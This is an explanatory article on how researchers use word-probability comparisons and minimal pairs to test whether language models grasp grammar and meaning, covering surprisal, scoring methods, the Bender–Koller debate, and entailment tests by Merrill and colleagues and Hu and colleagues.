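# What word-probability comparisons can and cannot show about whether language models understand meaning

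## What is a word-probability comparison, and how is it used to test for meaning?

A word-probability comparison tests a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by checking which of two words or sentences the model gives a higher probability. In the 2010s linguists and computer scientists began to use these comparisons to find out how much grammar models had learned. Others have since used them to test for meaning. If a model gives a higher probability to a word that fits what a text says than to one that does not, they take this as evidence that the model has learned something about what the text means. The test takes little extra computation, because a model computes the probabilities anyway. However, a word can be probable for many reasons other than fitting the meaning.

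### From the next token to the whole sentence

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, called the context. Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives the example of a model that, given the context "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". These are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of a word given its context. The first is written P(all | So long and thanks for), where the bar means "given". The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so if one word's probability rises, the combined probability of the others falls.

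Models predict tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. If a test word consists of several tokens, its probability depends on all of them.

A model gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which it predicts billions of tokens of text, one after another, and developers adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which also changes the probabilities. Researchers can run comparisons on either sort of model if they have access to the probabilities, but for some commercial systems they do not. *CxMP* (2026), a set of test pairs about the meanings of grammatical constructions, therefore prompts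 GPT-5 to choose the more likely of two sentences.

The probability of a whole sentence follows from the probabilities of its tokens by the chain rule. The rule multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Products of word probabilities shrink quickly. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate the probability of "I want English food" using a very simple model that looks back only one word. Multiplying the five probabilities (0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, the last for the end of the sentence) gives 0.000031. For a long text, the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

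Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so reversing the sign avoids negative values. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" has low surprisal and "Tokyo" has high surprisal. The term comes from information theory and does not imply that a model feels surprise.

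The following example works through a short sentence. The probabilities are invented, and chosen so that their logarithms are whole numbers. The logarithms are in base 2, which gives surprisal in bits.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it (invented) | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| room | 1/64 | 6 |
| was | 1/4 | 2 |
| dark | 1/32 | 5 |
| Whole sentence | 1/131,072 | 17 |

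Suppose "bright" has a probability of 1/128, or 7 bits, as the last token. "The room was bright" then has a total surprisal of 19 bits, compared with 17 for "The room was dark". The first three tokens add 12 bits to both sentences and cancel out. The remaining difference of 2 bits means that "dark" is four times as probable as "bright". Neither total is very informative alone, because a surprisal of 17 bits could come from a short, odd sentence or a slightly longer, ordinary one.

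Researchers use minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one controlled respect, usually one word. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sentence can be grammatical but improbable, so a good pair holds constant the other things that affect probability, such as length and the rarity of the words.

### Three forms of comparison

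The two sentences in a minimal pair can differ in the word being scored or in the context. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows both kinds. All the other words that could follow share the remaining probability.

| Context | "dark" | "bright" |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp was not on, so the room was … | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| The lamp was on, so the room was … | 0.12 | 0.08 |

One form of comparison looks at the probabilities of two words after the same context, which means reading along a row. After "not on", the model gives "dark" sixteen times the probability of "bright", which is the right ranking. It also ranks "dark" higher after "on", where "bright" should be more probable.

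Another form compares one word's probability after two contexts, which means reading down a column. "Dark" is more probable after "not on" than after "on", and "bright" is more probable after "on" than after "not on", so both results are right. The same four numbers score only one out of two by rows, because "dark" is more probable than "bright" in both rows. Comparing by columns removes this general advantage for "dark", since the scored word is the same on both sides.

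The remaining form compares the probabilities of two whole sentences. It is the most flexible because the sentences may differ anywhere, but it also counts every word after the difference, which can mislead. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) give an example in *BLiMP*, a large collection of minimal pairs for English grammar. A model might give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats" and still correctly rank "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous", because "are numerous" is a far more common sequence than "is numerous". When Warstadt and colleagues tried all three forms on the parts of their collection that allowed it, overall accuracy was much the same, but accuracy on particular points of grammar differed. For example, one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement when the comparison included the ends of the sentences.

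### Scoring, and what 50% means

The model gets a pair right if it gives the better member the higher probability, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. The size of the difference in probability does not affect the score. The right word doesn't have to be the model's first choice because, as *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) points out, the score depends only on the candidates chosen in advance. In the lamp example, "quiet" could be more probable than either "dark" or "bright" without affecting the result.

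With two candidates, random guessing is right 50% of the time. The Georgian test has three forms of each noun, one valid and two invalid, and counts an answer as right only if the model gives the valid form a higher probability than both invalid ones. Random guessing would therefore be right a third of the time.

Some tests pair two contexts with two sentences. In an item from *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after the left turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" should be more probable after the right turn. A model earns a full point for getting both right and half a point for getting one. A model whose answers don't depend on the context scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

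On many tests, a crude method scores above chance. On BLiMP, a model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%. A similar model scored 79% on the simplest agreement pairs from Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). When the noun and verb had never appeared together in its training data, it chose the more frequent verb form. A score above 50% therefore shows that the rankings are not random, but it doesn't show what produced them.

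When the two sentences differ in length, adding up the log probabilities of their tokens puts the longer one at a disadvantage. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) and *CxMP* both use a common correction, dividing the sum by the number of tokens. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP, also corrects for word frequency. It takes the log probability of the sentence, subtracts the log probability its words would have from their overall frequency alone, and divides by the number of tokens. Such choices can change which sentence scores higher, so two accuracy figures are comparable only if the scoring was the same.

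### From grammar to meaning

The method developed around subject-verb agreement, a point of grammar that doesn't depend on what a sentence is about. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether a neural network trained to predict words gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, such as "are" over "is" in this example. Over a large set of sentences from Wikipedia, it was wrong only 6.78% of the time, but most of those sentences were easy. A network trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural was wrong 0.83% of the time, and even a version of that network that saw only the nouns was wrong less than 5% of the time. In the hardest sentences,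 with several misleading nouns between subject and verb, the word-predicting network did worse than chance.

*Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports work in which networks trained only to predict the next word predicted agreement with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. This contradicts the earlier conclusion of Linzen and colleagues, who had studied networks of the same general type, that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement.

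Marvin and Linzen built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates instead of searching a corpus for suitable sentences. This let them balance singular and plural subjects, so that a model could not score higher just by favoring singular verbs. They also switched to comparing whole sentences, because some errors don't depend on the verb form. In the pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", the second sentence is faulty because it combines "most" with "ever".

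BLiMP then widened the range to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. GPT-2, a model from 2019, ranked 81.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 88.6% for individual people. The format has since spread to Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish and other languages. In November 2026, Popa and colleagues reported that two Romanian models scored 90% and 92% on pairs where people scored 96%.

BLiMP already touches on meaning through pairs that test quantifiers, which are words and phrases that indicate how many. GPT-2 scored 71.3% on these pairs, below its overall score, while people scored 86.6%. In one pair, "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is acceptable English and "No boy knew at most six guys" is not. A model can get this right by learning where "at most" tends to appear, without learning what "at most six" rules out. Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating success on one of BLiMP's phenomena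 as proof of human-like knowledge.

Tests of meaning use pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one makes sense or fits the context. In a grammar pair, the two sentences convey nearly the same message, the content a speaker sets out to express, so the message cannot explain much of the difference in probability. In a meaning pair the messages differ, so the difference in probability may partly reflect that one message is more common than the other.

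### What "meaning" may cover

Researchers who say they test for meaning may be testing quite different things. The narrowest is the meaning of single words. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in the verb, and the model has to assign a higher probability to the verb that fits the context than to one that does not.

Logical words, such as "not", "all", "few", "or" and "if", contribute to the truth of a claim in the same way whatever its subject. "Not" reverses a claim about lamps just as it reverses one about taxes. A reader who knows the word can apply it to a claim they have never met before. Logical words are therefore a demanding test, because familiarity with the topic should not be needed and cannot replace knowing the word.

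Word meanings and logical words create relations between sentences, above all entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ana and Ben left" entails "Ana left" but not "Ana and Ben left together", though it would be natural to suppose they did. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, uses entailment in some of the test pairs. In one, the background states that Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. This entails that the pub only serves drinks at the BAR, but not that it only serves DRINKS at the bar, since it may serve food there too. The words are identical, but the stress, shown by capitals or similar marks, determines what "only" excludes. The test had 282 such pairs, with "only", "too", "not" and other stress-sensitive patterns, and all seventeen models ranked significantly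 more of them correctly than expected by chance. Pasternak also ran the pairs without the background. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some pairs could be ranked correctly without it, but the difference between the two conditions was large enough to show that the background mattered.

Last, there is knowledge of the world, such as knowing that dropped things fall or that a boss pays a salary. Ivanova and colleagues tested this knowledge using sentences that are plausible or implausible after a given context. A plausible sentence may or may not be entailed by the context. The best of the twenty models they tried, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 80%, compared with 95% for people.

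These four are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a model assigns "dark" a higher probability than "bright" after "The lamp was not on, so the room was". The model might rank the words correctly because it has learned how "not" changes the meaning of "on". It would also need some knowledge of the world, since logic alone doesn't connect lamps with dark rooms, and a room can be bright at noon with the lamp off. But the same ranking could arise even if "not" contributed nothing. "Dark" is a more frequent word than "bright", "the room was dark" is a stock phrase in fiction, and lamps are often mentioned along with darkness. Similar problems arise for rarer expressions. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), a study of phrases such as "let alone", lists world knowledge, a more probable word and the order in which things are mentioned as influences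 that could affect a model's preference apart from the meaning of the phrase. The ranking of "dark" above "bright" doesn't by itself show which of these causes produced it, or whether the model would have ranked the two words differently if the sentence had said the lamp was on.

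## Why might next-word probabilities carry information about meaning at all?

People choose what to write partly according to what it means, so meaning affects which words follow which. A model that predicts words well may therefore have to learn something about that effect. The linguist Zellig Harris similarly proposed in "Distributional Structure" (1954) that linguists could use patterns in how sentences occur together as data for a theory of meaning.

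*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who has just written "I have two cats". The writer is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing new. "One is orange" is a better continuation because it is consistent with the first sentence and adds information. All three continuations are grammatical, so grammar can't explain the difference. A sentence's probability follows from the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that learns to predict tokens is also learning which sentences tend to follow which.

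### The argument that text is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. They distinguish form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Those intentions concern things outside language, so a model trained only to predict text has access to the form but not to the intentions.

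Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns, from statistical patterns alone, to predict how one of them will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk may go well. But when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only give a stock reply such as "Cool idea, great job!", because nothing in the messages has connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with the objects. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

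The sensible advice that today's chatbots give about bears doesn't settle whether Bender and Koller are right. Their argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and developers usually also train chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers.

A second thought experiment concerns a model that has seen all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but has never seen what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller argue that it would have no basis for working out a program's output. Julian Michael, in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), and Christopher Potts both replied that code often includes tests in which programmers state the result they expect. For example, the second part of the Python snippet "x = 3; assert x == 3" asserts that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions that hold, a model could learn from many such snippets what "x = 3" does. Ordinary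 sentences might help in a similar way, because people mostly try to say what is true. Bender and Koller accept that tests in code offer a learner something beyond form, but only if a developer has equipped the learner to recognize and interpret them.

The two sides partly disagree about what "meaning" should cover. If it is the link between the word "coconut" and coconuts, a learner cannot get it from knowing which sentences follow which. But entailment holds between sentences, so a learner might discover that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without being able to pick out a cat. Evidence that a model tracks entailment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Bender and Koller reject, and they allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning".

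In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) analyzed mathematically how much a learner could learn about meaning from assertions. Their imaginary learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than real text would give. The learner succeeds if its representations show which expressions have the same value.

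In some languages, such as simple arithmetic, an expression has the same value wherever it appears. The learner can always succeed in these languages by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and labeling each expression with the first string that has the same value. "2+6" and "4+4" then get the same label, and the learner finds it after a finite number of questions.

A learner is not guaranteed to succeed once values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues wrote a family of short programs that check whether a number n is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. Any finite set of questions covers only finitely many values of n. If the check comes out true for every n up to 1,000, M could be 1,001 or infinite, so the learner can't tell which language it is dealing with, even though the two give different results for larger n.

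This proof sets a very high standard, since the learner has to be right in infinitely many contexts. If n had a known maximum, the learner could find M with a few questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person with the same evidence couldn't identify an unlimited M either. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code, partly because the truth of a sentence can depend on circumstances that the text doesn't mention. Their proof rules out a general guarantee that assertions reveal all of meaning, but a model could still learn a good deal about entailment from text.

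### Deriving a test for entailment

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine whether one sentence entails another.

The argument starts with unrealistically simple speakers, who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. If x entails y, everyone who believes x also believes y, so a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, some people who believe x don't believe y, so y is less likely than a repetition. Sentences that x entails are therefore among the most probable continuations of x.

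Real speakers also try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice emphasized in the 1970s. Merrill and colleagues therefore define a more realistic speaker, which they call Gricean and which one could also call cooperative. Suppose a cooperative speaker with beliefs w has just said x. The probability that the speaker now says y is

P(y | x, w) ∝ e^(information − cost)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a sentence is more likely when its information is higher and its cost is lower. Information measures how much y helps a listener who has already heard x to identify the speaker's beliefs. If y raises the probability the listener gives to those beliefs from 1/8 to 1/2, its information is the logarithm of 4. Cost reflects the length or complexity of y. The full model also multiplies information by a constant weight, which doesn't affect the steps below.

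Now compare saying y with ending the text after x. Ending the text conveys no information. If x entails y, saying y conveys none either, because the listener could already have worked it out. Only the costs remain:

P(y | x, w) / P(end | x, w) = e^(cost(end) − cost(y))

This ratio is the same for every speaker who believes x, whatever else they believe. It therefore also holds for a corpus that mixes texts by many speakers. Taking logarithms gives

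log P(x y) − log P(x end) = cost(end) − cost(y)

Here P(x y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and P(x end) is the probability that the text is x alone.

The cost of y is unknown, but there is a way to remove it. Every sentence entails itself, so the same reasoning applies when y follows y:

log P(y y) − log P(y end) = cost(end) − cost(y)

Subtracting this equation from the previous one cancels the costs and leaves the entailment score, which is zero if x entails y:

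score = log P(x y) − log P(x end) − log P(y y) + log P(y end)

If y adds something new, some speakers have a reason to say it, which raises P(x y) and pushes the score above zero. If y contradicts x, a speaker who believes x won't say it, and the score falls far below zero. The table illustrates this with invented numbers in base 2. The first sentence is "I have two cats", and all three second sentences take the same effort to say.

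| Second sentence (y) | log P(x y) − log P(x end) | log P(y y) − log P(y end) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat. (entailed) | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| I have a dog. (new information) | −4 | −8 | 4 |
| I have no pets. (contradiction) | −14 | −8 | −6 |

A score of zero does not quite prove entailment. In a later correction to the 2022 paper, Merrill and colleagues noted that the score can also be near zero when y almost contradicts x, meaning that the two can be true together but rarely are. An example is "Today is the hottest day of the year" and "It is snowing."

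Merrill and colleagues tried the test on an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world. They generated up to 10 million texts from simulated cooperative speakers and estimated probabilities from them. On average, scores were much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for others. A simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two separated the pairs better than counts of whole texts did.

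Counting would be impractical for real English. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing four-word sentences this way would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, a large model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. Language models can estimate the probability of sentences that have never occurred, but the score also depends on P(y y), the probability of saying the same thing twice in a row. People rarely do this, so a model can estimate P(y y) badly and still predict ordinary text well. This is why Merrill and colleagues doubted in 2022 that the test would work on the language models of the time.

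### The test on real models

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues found that the test did work, but in the opposite direction. They applied it to twelve models, ranging from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to Llama-2 with 70 billion. Some were base models, and others had further training to follow instructions. The test sentences came from four large collections, RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, in which people had labeled whether one sentence entails another. RTE had about 2,500 pairs and MNLI almost 393,000. The researchers also used five smaller sets, built from templates, that each tested one kind of entailment.

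Merrill and colleagues used ROC-AUC, which doesn't require choosing a cutoff for "near zero". It is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without entailment. A result of 50 means the score doesn't separate them. The theory predicts that entailed pairs score near zero and pairs with new information score higher, so the result should be below 50.

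On all four large collections it was above 50. Entailed sentences tended to have higher scores, so the score carried information about entailment, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Contradictions could have caused this, because the theory also predicts that they score lower than entailed sentences. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without contradictions, and entailed sentences still tended to score higher.

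Models that were better at predicting text generally separated the pairs better. In Pythia-12B, whose developers saved copies at many points during training, the separation improved sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens. Merrill and colleagues also used a simple statistical procedure to set the weight of each of the four log probabilities. The resulting weights mostly matched the reversed test, although the two terms containing only y counted for less.

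The smaller sets gave a mixed picture:

| Set | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Scores of entailed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Mostly lower, as predicted |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly lower, as predicted |
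| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Higher |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Higher |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Higher |

The quantifier result is less surprising than it looks, because "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence, and the original theory also predicts that it will score lower than "Some of the crops failed". In the dative set, "Liam baked Noah" would be strange after any sentence, and a model could give "Liam baked a cake" a higher probability for that reason alone. The connective set is the clearest exception to the reversal, and it tests logical words ("or" and "and") most directly.

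### How often people state what already follows

One possible reason for the reversal is that people repeat themselves more than cooperative speakers would. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences entailed by the previous five sentences in books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and online answers to questions. They kept only sentences that two automatic classifiers both marked as entailed, then removed mistakes by hand. Entailed sentences made up 0.24% of the sample from Wikipedia, 0.27% from books, 0.38% and 1.88% from two news collections, 0.50% from reviews and 0.82% from online answers. The true rates are probably higher, because this method left out entailed sentences that only one classifier caught.

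Even 0.24%, or about one sentence in 400, is far more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues assume that a speaker could always replace an entailed sentence with an equally long one that carries 10 units of information, which they consider a cautious figure for a typical sentence. A cooperative speaker would then choose the entailed sentence at most once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) cases.

About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something, often for emphasis. One reviewer complained of getting a lemon in a beer, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer listed what was wrong with some oysters, then called them disappointing.

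Merrill and colleagues considered two ways to change the model of the speaker. In one, speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If this caused the reversal, stating x several times before y should restore the original direction, since the listener would almost certainly have noticed x. But the result stayed reversed. Repeating x helped separate the pairs, but adding blank spaces instead helped nearly as much, so the benefit probably came from the extra computation models do on longer texts.

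The other change is to let the cost of y depend on what came before. An explanation can make its conclusion easier to understand, which gives speakers a reason to state the conclusion even though it already follows. The score then becomes

score = original score + (cost that x saves for y) − (cost that y saves for itself)

If x makes y much easier to process, the reduction in effort can outweigh the loss of information and give entailed sentences higher scores. Merrill and colleagues suggest that "or" and "and" may be exceptions because the second sentence introduces a new person, whom the first has not prepared the listener for. They don't fully explain when the reduction should be large enough to reverse the result.

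Speakers who choose at random among their beliefs make entailed continuations as probable as any other, cooperative speakers avoid them, and speakers who explain themselves may favor them. If a model ranks an entailed sentence above new information, a researcher therefore can't tell from the ranking alone whether the model has succeeded or failed. That depends on what people with something to say would have written, so using such rankings as evidence about meaning requires a theory of how speakers choose what to say.

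### Could shared words explain the reversal?

Word repetition is a simpler explanation that needs no theory of speakers. An entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it, and models tend to give a higher probability to words that have just occurred. If entailed sentences share more words with the first sentence than non-entailed sentences do, they could get higher scores even if the model had learned nothing about entailment. *MERGE* (2025), a test of how well models generalize when judging entailment, describes word overlap and sentence length as well-known shortcuts. Bender and Koller cite an earlier finding that BERT, a model from 2018, relied on overlap to judge pairs from MNLI, one of the collections in the 2024 study. BERT did far worse than chance on new sentences chosen so that overlap would mislead it.

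Merrill and colleagues checked for the effect of length. Since length lowers a sentence's probability, entailed sentences could score higher just by being shorter. On the four large collections, the score separated the pairs better than length did, so length can't account for the whole result. But the comparison doesn't address shared words or relatedness. For example, "Paris" could make "France" more probable whatever the sentence says.

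The same doubt applies to an experiment offered as support for the explanation account. Merrill and colleagues put irrelevant sentences between a statement and its consequence, as in "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France." In the largest models, the score fell as they added irrelevant sentences. They expected this if "Olivia lives in Paris" makes the conclusion easier to process. But the score could also fall because the word "Paris" has less effect on "France" when other place names come between them.

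The passive set is harder to explain by word overlap. "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" each repeat one name from "Olivia saw Mia", so counting shared words can't separate them. A model might still prefer "Mia" because it was the last name mentioned.

In the connective set, too, the continuations differ only in "or" and "and". The lower score for "I saw James or Olivia" fits the original theory, but it could also arise because people more often join two names with "and" after "I saw". The terms log P(y y) and log P(y end) should remove such differences, since they are meant to cancel whatever makes y unlikely in itself. Merrill and colleagues point out that language models readily copy text they have just seen and may therefore overestimate P(y y). If a model gives almost any repeated sentence a high probability, these terms will be similar for both continuations and cancel very little.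 The comparison would then depend mostly on how probable each continuation is after "I saw James", including any general preference for "and" over "or".

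## Why does a sentence's probability mix meaning with other things?

A sentence can be improbable because it breaks a rule of grammar, or because people rarely have a reason to say what it expresses. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky illustrated the difference with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence was very improbable when he coined it, but English speakers recognize it as grammatical, unlike "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky predicted that a ranking of word sequences by how closely they match the statistics of English would have "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

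Language models behave as he predicted. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) reports that the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" has a surprisal of about 49 bits in GPT-2, while the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" has about 55 bits. This makes the grammatical sentence roughly 64 times less probable.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues explain such cases with a simple account of how people produce text. A speaker has a message to express, and either follows the rules of grammar in putting it into words or makes an error. The probability of a sentence s is then

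P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Σ means adding up the results for every possible message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error. P(m) is the probability that someone tries to express message m. P(g | m) is the probability that they follow the grammar (g = 1) or make an error (g = 0) when expressing it. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the attempt produces sentence s.

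To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical sentence. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, so the researchers treat the choice of wording as part of the message.

Their main example is the eight strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The other five can arise only through an error. On Earth, people talk about the moon more often than about a moon, and rarely about several moons. GPT-2's probabilities reflect both grammar and message. On average the grammatical strings have lower surprisal, but so do the strings with the singular "moon", and GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".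 "The moon emerge" differs by one error from "The moon emerges", and that message is so common that even a faulty version of it can be more probable than a correct sentence about several moons.

### Why minimal pairs work for grammar

Hu and colleagues assume that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. They write the probability of an error as ε (the Greek letter epsilon) and the number of different errors a speaker could make as K. Nearly all of a grammatical sentence's probability then comes from speakers who express its message correctly:

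log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

The sign ≈ means "is approximately equal to". To produce a version with one particular error, a speaker must have the same message, make an error, and make that error out of the K possible ones:

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the message:

log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ −log(ε/K)

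Since ε/K is less than 1, the right-hand side is positive, so the grammatical sentence should be more probable. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, speakers make an error 1 time in 64 and there are 16 possible errors, so a particular error adds 10 bits of surprisal.

| Message | Surprisal of the grammatical sentence | Surprisal with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 bits | 30 bits |
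| Less common | 35 bits | 45 bits |
| Rare | 50 bits | 60 bits |

Within each row, the grammatical sentence is more probable. But the faulty sentence with the common message (30 bits) is more probable than the grammatical sentences with the less common message (35 bits) and the rare message (50 bits).

A comparison of two sentences is therefore a fair test of grammar only if both express nearly the same message. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model might give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia", even if it has learned when to use "herself".

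### What changes when the meaning differs

Hu and colleagues apply their framework to grammar. The following extension to tests of meaning is not theirs, but it uses the same approximation. Suppose two sentences are both grammatical and express different messages, m₁ and m₂. Each sentence's log probability is roughly that of its message, so

log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

The two sentences in a grammar pair express the same message, so the difference in their probabilities reflects the grammatical error in one of them. The sentences in a meaning pair are both grammatical but express different messages, so the difference reflects how often people express each message, whether or not it is true. For example, nearly everyone has two kidneys, but people mostly mention the number when someone has only one. A model that predicts text accurately could therefore give "She has only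 one kidney" a higher probability than "She has two kidneys".

Most tests of meaning supply a context, c, and the equation then becomes

log P(s₁ | c) − log P(s₂ | c) ≈ log P(m₁ | c) − log P(m₂ | c)

The comparison now depends on what people say after the context c. Its meaning can affect what they say, because a writer who has just said that the lamp was not on has less reason to call the room bright. But the writer's habits and interests also affect it, which is why few people who have just mentioned their two cats would add that they have a cat.

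A test could therefore give a high score to a model that ignores "not", if the right answers are also what people say most often. It could also give a low score to a model that predicts exactly what people write, if the right answers are true but rarely worth saying. Comparing the same words after two contexts can cancel part of this difference, as in the lamp example.

Wording also matters because the framework treats it as part of the message. "The room was dark" and "The room was unlit" say nearly the same thing, but writers choose "dark" much more often. The approximation also assumes that the model has learned accurate probabilities and that neither sentence is a single small mistake away from a much more common one. "They ate the desert" is grammatical, but most of its probability may come from people who meant "dessert".

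### Testing the framework

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions about grammar and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used four base models: GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

If a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, the ungrammatical sentence in a pair should be more probable when its grammatical partner is more probable. Grammar alone would make all ungrammatical sentences about equally improbable. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the partners' probabilities in both languages. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose members differed more in meaning. The researchers estimated this difference with a separate model that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers.

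The framework also predicts that the difference between people's acceptability ratings for the two sentences in a pair will correlate with the difference in log probability, because the message affects both sentences equally. Hu and colleagues found this correlation in English and Chinese, using ratings from earlier studies in which participants scored sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale. They also expected the correlation to weaken as the two sentences differed more in meaning. It did in English, but the Chinese results, from only 213 pairs, showed no clear pattern.

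Before this analysis, the researchers removed pairs of sentences that had too little in common. One pair in the English collection matched a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", which nobody would produce while trying to say something about apples.

The remaining prediction is that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they are no longer in pairs. Hu and colleagues measured the separation with AUC, which Merrill and colleagues used for entailment. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation.

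The invented table above shows how a model can do well on pairs and still have a low AUC. The model gets all three pairs right. But comparing every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one gives nine comparisons, and the grammatical sentence is more probable in only six of them, so the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. If the three grammatical sentences had surprisals of 20, 24 and 28 bits instead, the grammatical sentence would be more probable in all nine comparisons and the AUC would be 1.

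The results on real English sentences were similar. The models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly, but the AUC for the pooled sentences did not exceed 0.75 with any of the five scoring methods Hu and colleagues used.

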